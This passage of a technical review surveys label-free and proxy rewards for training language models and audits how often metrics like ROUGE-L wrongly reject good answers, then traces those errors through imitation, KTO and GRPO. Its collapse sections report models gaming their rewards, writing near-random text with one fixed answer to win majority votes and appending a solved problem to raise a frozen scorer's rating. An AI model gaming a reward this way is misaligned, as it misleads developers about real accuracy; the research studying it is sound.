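| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Average spread of the token probabilities, with the sign reversed | Repetition |

The short responses result from multiplying token probabilities. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.12. A 100-token response with a probability of 0.95 per token has a total of only 0.006, though the model was surer of every token. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short responses, but a model can then raise its average by padding a response with predictable phrases, including ones it has already written.

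### Gains early in training

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), reports the strongest results for a confidence reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small openly released model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. For comparison, they also trained the same model with rewards based on majority votes and, separately, on stored answers.

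| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% |

In mathematics, training with majority-vote answers worked almost as well as training with stored answers. Training with self-certainty scored a few points lower in mathematics but highest on both programming tests, even though the training problems included no programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the self-certainty reward covering the whole text rather than only the final answer.

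The mathematics gains look less favourable in light of their results after ten training steps. By then, the model trained with self-certainty had already scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on stored answers had scored lower, at 75.8% and 59.6%, but it continued to improve.

An accuracy gain within ten steps may not reflect better reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty, and they counted correct answers separately from correctly formatted ones. In 20 steps, MATH500 accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, but the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, while badly formatted responses fell from 67 to 3. After 40 steps, there were 261 correct answers. (The paper prints 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) Before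 training, some responses reached the correct answer but continued with expressions of doubt until they hit the length limit. Training made responses shorter and more decisive, so more of them ended with an answer in the required box. That is useful, but a developer could also achieve it by rewarding the format alone.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, report larger gains with the binary majority-vote label. They used a bigger model already specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and took 32 responses to each question. At its best, training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition tests it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy essentially matched the best result from training with stored answers.

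*TTRL* (2025) applies majority vote to the test questions themselves, with 64 responses per vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of the same model's majority answer on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The model was trained on those questions, though without their answers, so the figure doesn't measure its accuracy on new ones.

### When accuracy falls

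On DAPO, the third and hardest training set that Shafayat and colleagues used, accuracy under the majority-vote reward peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on stored answers kept improving accuracy. The reward jumped when accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Identical answers always win the vote, so this strategy earns the maximum reward.

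Accuracy can fall much sooner with self-certainty. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 58.3% on MATH500 at step 20 to 45.4% at step 80, below where it had started. The instruction-tuned version, which had little formatting to learn, got worse from the start, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%. Step counts aren't directly comparable between studies, because Zhang and colleagues used 128 questions per step and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. Accuracy peaked after about 2,600 questions in the Zhang study and 6,400 to 9,600 in the Shafayat study.

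Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was still above its starting accuracy after 80 steps with every reward, and suggested that its mathematical knowledge protected it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) followed the same model for longer and found that self-certainty training collapsed after about 200 steps, while majority-vote training remained stable. Every other combination of model and subject in that study failed under prolonged training with these rewards.

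He and colleagues conclude that better settings can only postpone the collapse. They tuned the training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base for each of their five scores, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The starting model mattered more. With majority vote, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The amount of data also mattered. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to rising rewards for wrong answers. The researchers attribute this difference to a model's ability to memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

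The damage also depends on which score is used. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after their mathematics training collapsed. Models trained on self-certainty or entropy also got worse at those tasks, while models trained on majority vote did about as well as before. A likely reason is that the majority-vote models had mainly learned to give a fixed wrong answer in the final answer box, and most of their reasoning was still intact.

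One remedy is to stop training at the peak, which Shafayat and colleagues could find with reference answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170. The method then still needs some reference answers.

Another option is to take the labels from a frozen copy of the starting model, though two studies seem to disagree on whether this helps. Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen majority-vote labels made training more stable without much loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for self-certainty. With a frozen copy as scorer, the model learned by about step 100 to append a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer was updated along with the model. The results probably differ because a frozen vote is one fixed answer per question, which rewording a response can't change, while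 a frozen scorer rates any text, so training can push the model toward text the scorer overrates.

### Whether training reinforces confident errors

The main argument against these labels is that they reward whatever answer the model already favors. He et al. derive this effect for majority vote. If the majority answer has probability *p*, an update carried to its optimum multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by exp(1/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With λ = 1, three such updates raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates stop short of that optimum, but as long as the same answer keeps its majority, its probability approaches 100% whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for the model's most probable answer.

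He et al. observed this when they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as a graded reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether such errors cause the collapse. It compared three models, one trained on true labels, one on majority-vote labels, and one on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. The second model improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, while the third remained stable. The share of correct votes had been falling steadily before the decline, because each round of training on wrong votes produced more of them. Wrong votes therefore do harm in the long run, but removing them required the true answers, so the experiment doesn't show how to prevent the collapse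 without labels.

Other results are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the argument. He et al. trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because its majority answer to them was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet accuracy on two other mathematics tests had improved.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that training combines the updates from many questions into a single change to the model. One question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, so a wrong vote has little effect unless many wrong votes push the model the same way. The researchers measured this by comparing the direction of the expected update under various rewards with its direction under correct labels. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

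| Reward | Labels that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |

Random labeling errors left the direction unchanged, but it was nearly destroyed when the same number of errors systematically marked the longest correct responses bad and the shortest incorrect ones good. A cut-off on token F1 with a short reference answer tends to make similar errors, so the tolerance for wrong votes that Wilson and colleagues found is no reason to expect tolerance for errors in overlap labels. Reward models and self-certainty also consistently favor certain kinds of responses, and both fell measurably short of the correct direction.

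The training results fit the theory at first. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected by chance. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on stored correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

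Those runs lasted only 20 steps, whereas the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues describe took hundreds. Wilson and colleagues found that errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would, and they expect majority vote to fail where the same misconception affects many questions. A model that gives one fixed answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error. So wrong votes can cancel out early in training, when they differ from question to question, and still cause a collapse later, once the model's mistakes have become alike.

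## How often acceptable responses are labelled bad

A proxy's rate of wrong rejections can be either the share of acceptable responses that it rejects or the share of its rejections that are wrong. These two figures can be very different.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 responses are acceptable, and a proxy rejects 14% of those and 99% of the other 400. It then rejects 84 acceptable responses and 396 unacceptable ones. The proxy has rejected 14% of the acceptable responses (84/600), but they make up 17.5% of all the responses it rejects (84/480).

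The second rate depends on the model as well as on the proxy. If a share *a* of the responses is acceptable, and the proxy rejects a share *f* of the acceptable ones and *g* of the rest, then

share of rejections that are wrong = *af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*g*).

If *f* and *g* stay the same, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases this share from 17.5% to 56%. A "bad" label is therefore much less reliable on a response from a better model.

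The audits below compare the labels with verdicts from humans or, in some cases, an LLM judge. None of the audits involved training a model on the labels.

### An audit of 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues ran the fullest audit. They took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered all 300. One annotator checked all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference answer first and searching the web if that didn't settle it, and judged 499 correct. A second annotator independently judged 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271.

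For each model, the researchers tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one whose labels best matched the annotator's. For ROUGE-L, the best cut-offs were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. Even with these cut-offs, kappa between ROUGE-L and the annotator was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between the two people. The table gives the total errors across the three models. BERTScore, in the second row, compares the two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words.

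| Score | Cut-off | Acceptable answers rejected (of 499) | Rejections that were wrong | Unacceptable answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 to 0.07, best in hindsight | 48 (10%) | 19% | 197 (49%) |
| BERTScore | 0.84 to 0.85, best in hindsight | 128 (26%) | 32% | 127 (32%) |
| Entailment classifier | 0.01, best in hindsight | 187 (37%) | 40% | 120 (30%) |
| Entailment classifier | 0.5, fixed in advance | 468 (94%) | 54% | 6 (1%) |

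With cut-offs this low, ROUGE-L rejected few answers of any kind. At 0.07, a 20-word answer to a five-word reference passes if they share one word. These figures also make the metric look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same answers they tested them on. When they chose each cut-off using two thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, ROUGE-L rejected 63 acceptable answers (13%), and 23% of its rejections were wrong.

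A developer without human labels can't fit a cut-off this way and would probably borrow 0.3. Valjakka and colleagues give no error counts for that value, but the lengths of the answers suggest that it would reject acceptable ones. The 138 answers used in a later experiment, all passed by both annotators, had a median length of 51 words. To score 0.3, a 51-word answer must share at least nine words with the reference, in the same order. Many references in these datasets are far shorter than that ("Melbourne", "Joshua", "Jimmy Carter"), so long answers to those questions would fail however accurate they were.

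At the conventional cut-off of 0.5, the entailment classifier rejected 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. It tested whether the reference implied the answer, and a reference that is just the word "Melbourne", for example, doesn't imply a sentence about the course of a river.

### ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L labels, with a threshold of 0.3, with human judgment. Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. Three annotators each classed 200 answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the study counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799.

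The study reports "high precision" for ROUGE in one place and "extremely low precision" in another. Its table supports the second description. Precision was 0.401, meaning that people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "hallucinated" labels. Only one set of counts fits the table's figures for precision, recall and agreement.

| | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers rejected | 100 of 130 (77%) | 24 of 130 (18%) |
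| Rejections that were wrong | 100 of 167 (60%) | 24 of 91 (26%) |
| Unacceptable answers accepted | 3 of 70 (4%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |

These rates don't apply to Mistral's answers in general, because the researchers deliberately sought out answers on which ROUGE-L and the LLM judge disagreed. The counts imply that the two disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers, which is probably more than in a random sample. The paper's appendix suggests that they disagreed on all 200, but then they couldn't each have caught 67 of the same 70 hallucinated answers.

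Results for the full datasets are more useful here, although they rely on the LLM judge instead of people. On Mistral's answers to all 3,610 NQ-Open questions, ROUGE-L passed 7.8% and the judge passed 39.0%. Even if the judge passed every answer that ROUGE-L passed, ROUGE-L still rejected 80% of the answers that the judge passed (31.2 of 39.0 percentage points). The same calculation gives a minimum for each of the study's settings. "With examples" means that the prompt included five questions with very short answers.

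| Dataset | Model | Minimum share wrongly rejected, no examples | Minimum share wrongly rejected, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 4% |
| NQ-Open | Mistral-7B | 80% | 42% |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 0% |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 77% | 29% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 8% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 55% | 23% |

The true shares are higher wherever ROUGE-L also passed answers that the judge rejected. This must have happened on SQuAD when Llama was given examples, because ROUGE-L passed 22.0% of answers and the judge passed only 18.3%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also makes mistakes, but in the human audit it was much more often too strict than too lenient, so leniency probably doesn't explain the large gaps.

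The judge overruled a smaller share of ROUGE-L's rejections when the prompt included the five examples. Both prompts asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", but the models often didn't answer briefly without examples of how to do so. Averaged over the three datasets, adding the examples reduced the share of overruled rejections from 27% to 13% for Llama's answers and from 37% to 26% for Mistral's. The examples made much less difference for BLEU, and the judge overruled between 42% and 46% of its rejections in every case.

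### Exact match and high cut-offs

Exact match is even stricter, and it errs mostly by rejecting answers that people accept. Li and colleagues hired annotators to judge 42,090 model answers by rules adapted from trivia competitions. Two people judged 6,626 of these, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the researchers settled the disagreements themselves. They then randomly sampled 63 cases in which exact match and the human judgment differed. In 56 of them (89%), people had accepted an answer that exact match rejected.

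That 89% confirms that when exact match is wrong, it has usually been too strict. But it is neither of the two rates defined above. The researchers sampled only disagreements, so the figure would be the same however often exact match erred.

Ilia and Aziz sampled questions instead of disagreements, so their results give a better idea of how often acceptable answers are labelled bad. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of which were ambiguous, and collected answers from four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. A person judged every answer against a set of reference answers. A second person judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the TriviaQA questions and the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and the kappa between the two people was 0.88 and 0.75 respectively.

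Each labeller is rated by an F1 score that does not measure word overlap. This F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the labeller accepts). A labeller counts as good if its F1 is above 0.7 and bad if it is below 0.3. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the results depended heavily on the cut-off.

| Group | Labels from overlap metrics |
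|---|---|
| Good | ROUGE-L at 0.1 |
| Medium | ROUGE-L at 0.3; token F1 at 0.2 |
| Bad | Exact match; BLEU at 0.6 |

An F1 below 0.3 implies that exact match rejected more than four fifths of the acceptable answers. An answer identical to a reference is almost always right, so precision (the share of accepted answers that are acceptable) must be close to 1. Recall (the share of acceptable answers that were accepted) must then be below 0.3/1.7, or about 18%.

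The same inference doesn't work for ROUGE-L at 0.3, since its F1 score can also fall because it accepts wrong answers. F1 doesn't show the balance between the two kinds of error or which answers they affect. ROUGE-L at 0.1 and two LLM judges had similar F1 scores, but ROUGE-L seemed to reject more of the correct answers for which Llama had reported high confidence. The ranking of the labellers also varied by model and dataset.

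### Agreeing with the reference and being correct

A label can look accurate or inaccurate depending on an audit's standard for "acceptable". Valjakka and colleagues use two standards, faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer that makes a true claim the reference doesn't support is unfaithful, but it can still be factually correct. It fails on factual correctness only if the reference contradicts one of its claims or the answer gets a specific detail wrong, such as a name or date.

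The researchers illustrate this with a question about the capital of France, for which the reference answer is "Paris". The last column adds each answer's ROUGE-L score.

| Answer | Faithful? | Factually correct? | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| "Paris, the capital of France." | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | No | No | 0.40 |
| "Lyon." | No | No | 0.00 |

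Valjakka and colleagues treat ROUGE-L as a faithfulness label, but its scores match neither standard. It scores the answer with the false founding date above the one with the harmless true phrase because the false answer is one word shorter, as the denial was in the earlier Paris example.

Changing an LLM judge's prompt makes it possible to measure the effect of the standard on its own. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini two short prompts, one defining a hallucination by the faithfulness standard and the other by factual correctness. The judge rejected 266 of the 499 acceptable answers (53%) with the faithfulness prompt, but only 60 (12%) with the factual correctness prompt. It also accepted 67 unacceptable answers instead of 13, but total errors fell from 279 to 127. Adding a step-by-step decision procedure to the faithfulness prompt raised the number of acceptable answers rejected to 317.

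Judges also differ in how literally they apply the same prompt. Under the faithfulness prompt, which required rejecting anything that the reference didn't support, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the acceptable answers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 84. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt more closely, and most of those 381 rejections are errors only if the labels are meant to show whether the answers are true.

Human standards also vary, so comparing rates between audits is risky. The 900-answer audit accepts "I am not sure" because it asserts nothing false, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as incorrect. Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt included examples, and whether it is a mistake to reject those responses depends on the standard used. The trivia rules of Li and colleagues are strict in a different way, since they reject a bare year where the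 reference gives a full date. A developer who wants a helpful assistant would probably prefer the stricter rules on refusals, and so might welcome some of the rejections that Valjakka and colleagues count as wrong.

### Why acceptable responses fail

Overlap metrics penalise several kinds of acceptable response found in the audits and earlier tests. The table shows scores for one example of each kind, and only the pair in two languages is invented.

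| Cause | Reference answer | Acceptable response | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added true detail | Bergen | Bergen county, New Jersey | 0 | 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | By labeling it satire | as being satirical | 0 | 0 |
| Number format | 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Missing unit | four albums | four | 0 | 0.67 |
| Another language | Germany | Deutschland | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete references | Moscow | Saint Petersburg | 0 | 0 |

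The responses with the added detail and the missing unit would pass a lower cut-off on token F1. The other four would still fail, because they share no word with the reference and score the same as a wrong answer.

Acceptable responses are most often labelled bad because they contain added detail. *The Illusion of Progress* found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalising length, and that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were correct.

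Valjakka and colleagues tested this cause directly. They had GPT-5.6 Sol strip 140 answers that both annotators had passed down to their core. The model could only delete words, not change or reorder them. People checked that each core still gave the same answer and threw out two that didn't. GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, judged both versions of the remaining 138 answers. It rejected 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the stripped ones. Forty-five of the 73 passed once the extra material was gone, and 28 still failed. Another 4 answers passed in full but failed when stripped.

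The experiment used an LLM judge. Trimming would help less with ROUGE-L, because the trimmed answers still had a median of 12 words, the same length as the *Pride and Prejudice* answer that failed the 0.3 threshold against a one-word reference.

Paraphrase seems to matter less than length in question answering, though the evidence is indirect. Valjakka and colleagues also tested METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms from a dictionary. If synonyms were the main problem, METEOR should have agreed with human judgements better than ROUGE-L did, but at the best cut-offs its average kappa was 0.405, slightly below ROUGE-L's 0.433. However, a dictionary can only match single words and may miss pairs that are equivalent only in context. One such pair in *The Illusion of Progress* is "elevation" and "relief", given as answers to a question about what a topographic map shows.

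Even some models trained as judges make mistakes over format and units. Li and colleagues found that Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, marked down "four" when the reference was "four albums", although the question asked how many albums a band had recorded. It also misjudged "No." against "No", a difference that the text clean-up usually done before exact matching would remove. Differences of language are harder to remove, and *The Illusion of Progress* cites earlier findings that word overlap is particularly unreliable in multilingual settings.

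Incomplete references are the one cause that better text matching can't fix. The *Jeopardy!* clue in the table's last row asked for the capital that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had described in a 19th-century encyclopaedia-style entry. The stored answer was Moscow, and a contestant said Saint Petersburg. The show's panel accepted this because Russia's capital had changed during Kropotkin's lifetime. To do the same, a program would need information about that history or both cities on its list of answers. Even the experts may need to reconsider, as when they first rejected "endoscope" for "laparoscope" and later accepted it.

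### Which tasks suffer least

Acceptable responses are least often labelled bad when a question has one short answer and the model gives only that answer. Li and colleagues found that exact match and token F1 agreed well with human judgments on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, where the references are things like names and dates. Agreement was much lower on datasets whose references are phrases or sentences.

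A program can agree with an annotator on most answers and still reject a large share of the acceptable ones. On HotpotQA, the annotator in the 900-answer audit judged 72% of the answers to be hallucinated. A program that rejected every answer would therefore have agreed with the annotator 72% of the time while rejecting all the acceptable answers.

The form of the response also matters at least as much as the dataset. Li and colleagues found good agreement on several tasks, including NQ-Open, but on NQ-Open ROUGE-L rejected at least 80% of the Mistral answers that the LLM judge had passed. For Llama with examples in the prompt, it rejected at least 4% on the same questions. The string matcher for search agents, which had a kappa of 0.94, similarly benefited from the form of the answers it scored.

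Long answers are harder for almost every labeller, including people. In the 900-answer audit, 258 answers were cut off mid-sentence by a length limit, most of them on TruthfulQA. ROUGE-L's kappa was 0.45 on complete answers and 0.25 on truncated ones, and the second annotator's agreement with the first fell from 0.83 to 0.75. The entailment classifier at 0.5 was the exception, but its kappa was close to 0 on both kinds of answer. Truncation does not fully explain the difficulty, because with the factual-correctness prompt, the three best LLM judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

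Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers even in mathematics, which should be the easiest case because a program can often tell when two expressions are equal. In one 2025 study they rejected 14% of correct answers, and in another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejections were wrong. The first figure is a share of correct answers and the second is a share of rejections, so the two can be consistent. By the formula above, a checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and 99% of incorrect ones will be wrong in 38.5% of its rejections if about 82% of the answers are correct.

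## How the labels enter training and what their errors do

The same label changes a model differently depending on the training method. Three methods cover most uses of good-or-bad labels. The simplest trains the model to imitate only the responses labelled good. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also pushes the model away from responses labelled bad. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their labels.

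### Imitating the accepted responses

In this method the developer discards every response labelled bad and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest. For each kept response *y* to a prompt *x*, training lowers −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives *y* given *x*. Labelling errors remove good responses from the training data and train the model to imitate bad ones.

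In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 600 of them acceptable, the developer would keep 516 acceptable responses and 4 unacceptable ones. More than 99% of the training data would then be acceptable, compared with 60% of the model's original responses, but the developer would lose 84 acceptable responses.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation with two methods that also use the bad labels. In its game, a person describes abstract shapes and an eight-billion-parameter model selects them. A language model acted as the classifier, labelling each move by signs of approval or annoyance in the person's later messages. After three rounds of play and retraining, imitation had worked best, followed by a REINFORCE-style method and then KTO. Imitation ran for three more rounds and raised the share of games won from 31% to 82%. The original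 model, redeployed at the end, won only 33%, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the large number of possible moves, because labelling one move bad rules it out without identifying a better one. Label quality may have mattered too. Over 90% of the moves labelled good had satisfied the player or at least drawn a neutral reaction, but the bad labels may have been less accurate because the labelling prompt included an instruction to lean towards "negative" when a message sounded neutral.

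Training on bad labels also needs a limit because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so a method that lowers log π(*y*|*x*) for a bad response can keep lowering it indefinitely. In the REINFORCE-style runs, a bad move therefore counted as −0.1 and a good move as +1, and the update for a bad move shrank as the move became less probable.

### KTO and its reference point

KTO builds that restraint into the loss. Each training example consists of a prompt, a response and a label of true or false, the format that Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, expects. The method first measures how far training has already moved the response:

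*r* = log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. If the response has become twice as probable, *r* is 0.69. With σ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss that Ethayarajh and colleagues define is

- λ_D [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))] for a response labelled good;
- λ_U [1 − σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))] for a response labelled bad.

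The loss decreases as good responses move above the reference point *z*₀ and bad ones move below it. The loss curves for both flatten far from *z*₀, so no single response can dominate training. A larger β makes them flatten closer to *z*₀.

The reference point *z*₀ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the starting one. Computing it exactly would require slow sampling, so the program pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt from the same batch, averages *r* over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. If training makes a good response more probable by crude means, such as making all similar text more probable after any prompt, *z*₀ rises along with *r* and the loss barely improves. The model therefore has to learn what makes the response suit its own prompt. Leaving out *z*₀ lowered the score on the GSM8K mathematics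 test by 4 points.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on good labels be 1 to 1.5 times the total on bad ones, and Hugging Face recommends 1 to 1.33 times. A strict cut-off has a large effect on the weights needed. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L passed 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while an LLM judge passed 39%. With λ_U at 1, Ethayarajh and colleagues' range puts λ_D between 11.8 and 17.7 for the ROUGE-L labels, but between 1.6 and 2.3 for the judge's. The weights do not correct labelling errors, so a wrongly rejected answer still counts as bad.

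Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a cut-off to turn scores into good-or-bad labels, and giving more weight to scores of high magnitude, which would restore some of the information the cut-off discards. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of such information a weakness of KTO for long texts, whose quality varies by degrees.

### GRPO with eight responses

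GRPO has no fixed standard for a good label. It compares each response with the others in its group. If *R*ᵢ is the label of response *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the proxy accepts three of eight responses. The mean label is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantage is +1.29 for each accepted response and −0.77 for each rejected one.

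Suppose a fourth response was also acceptable, but the proxy rejected it. Correct labels would have given four responses an advantage of +1 and four −1. The one wrong label alters the update for the whole group because it changes every response's advantage. The rejected response goes from +1 to −0.77, the other three acceptable responses go from +1 to +1.29, and the four unacceptable ones go from −1 to −0.77.

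If all eight labels are the same, every label equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when a proxy rejects too many responses. At ROUGE-L's pass rate of 7.8%, the chance that all eight responses fail is 0.922⁸, or 52%. At the judge's pass rate of 39%, it is 2%. The actual chances would be higher, because some questions are much harder than others and failures cluster on them.

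A graded reward can still rank the responses in such a group. Suppose the eight have token F1 scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25. A cut-off of 0.3 rejects them all, but using the scores themselves as rewards gives the lowest-scoring response an advantage of −1.63 and the highest-scoring one +1.63.

That is useful if the higher scores belong to better responses. If they don't, dividing by the standard deviation makes the harm worse by enlarging small differences. In the earlier Paris example, the denial's F1 was only 0.07 higher than the correct sentence's. In a group with four of each, the denials get +1 and the correct sentences −1, as if the proxy had labelled the denials good and the correct sentences bad.

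### Constant error rates

Let *q* be the share of responses that are acceptable, *a* the chance that the proxy accepts an unacceptable response, and *b* the chance that it rejects an acceptable one. A response earns a good label either by being acceptable and escaping rejection, or by being unacceptable and slipping through. The expected label is therefore

*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*.

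If *a* and *b* are the same for every response and *a* + *b* is below 1, a model can raise its expected label only by raising *q*. The errors multiply the reward for raising *q* by 1 − *a* − *b*. When *a* + *b* equals 1, the labels carry no information, and when it is above 1, they reward lowering *q*. For the entailment classifier that rejected 94% of acceptable answers and accepted 1% of the others, the factor is about 0.05. On these assumptions, its labels would still reward improvement, but only about 5% as much as error-free labels would.

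*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. The standard deviation of the noisy labels is √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected label. The table applies the paper's formula to *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.5, so 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.48. The gap is the difference in expected advantage between an acceptable and an unacceptable response.

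| Acceptable responses | Gap with correct labels | Gap with noisy labels | Share of the signal that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.91 | 57% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.09 | 55% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.96 | 29% |

The division restores part of the loss when few responses are acceptable, but adds to it when most are, because the wrong rejections then create variation in the labels that is unrelated to quality. Wrong rejections therefore slow the training of a good model more than that of a poor one.

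Papers disagree on whether a weaker signal also leads to a worse final model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, whenever 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final result. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise makes the final model worse, though still better than the starting model. Their proof includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Rate or Fate?* also finds that training with such a penalty settles at an intermediate point.

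In the analysis of El Mansouri and colleagues, each update turns the current share *p* of acceptable responses into

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀) exp(−(1 − *a* − *b*)/(*c*√(μ(1 − μ))))),

where *p*₀ is the starting share and *c* is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that starts at 20%, with the same error rates as in the table. With *c* = 1, this sequence settles at 68% for correct labels and at 44% for noisy ones. With *c* = 0.2, it settles at almost 100% and at 97%. A weak penalty makes the two theories nearly agree.

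### Errors that depend on style

Overlap metrics reject long answers far more often than short ones, so their error rates vary with answer length. Suppose a model gives some short answers and some that include an explanation. The metric accepts 2% of unacceptable answers in both styles, but it rejects 5% of acceptable short answers and 50% of acceptable answers with an explanation.

| Style | Acceptable (*q*) | Wrongly rejected (*b*) | Expected label |
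|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 60% | 5% | 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.6 = 0.578 |
| Explained answer | 70% | 50% | 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.356 |

The explained answers are better, but the short ones get more good labels, so training favours the worse style. In a large GRPO group with equal numbers of each, correct labels would give explained answers an average advantage of +0.10 and short ones −0.10. The proxy's labels reverse the signs and roughly double the size, giving explained answers −0.22 and short ones +0.22.

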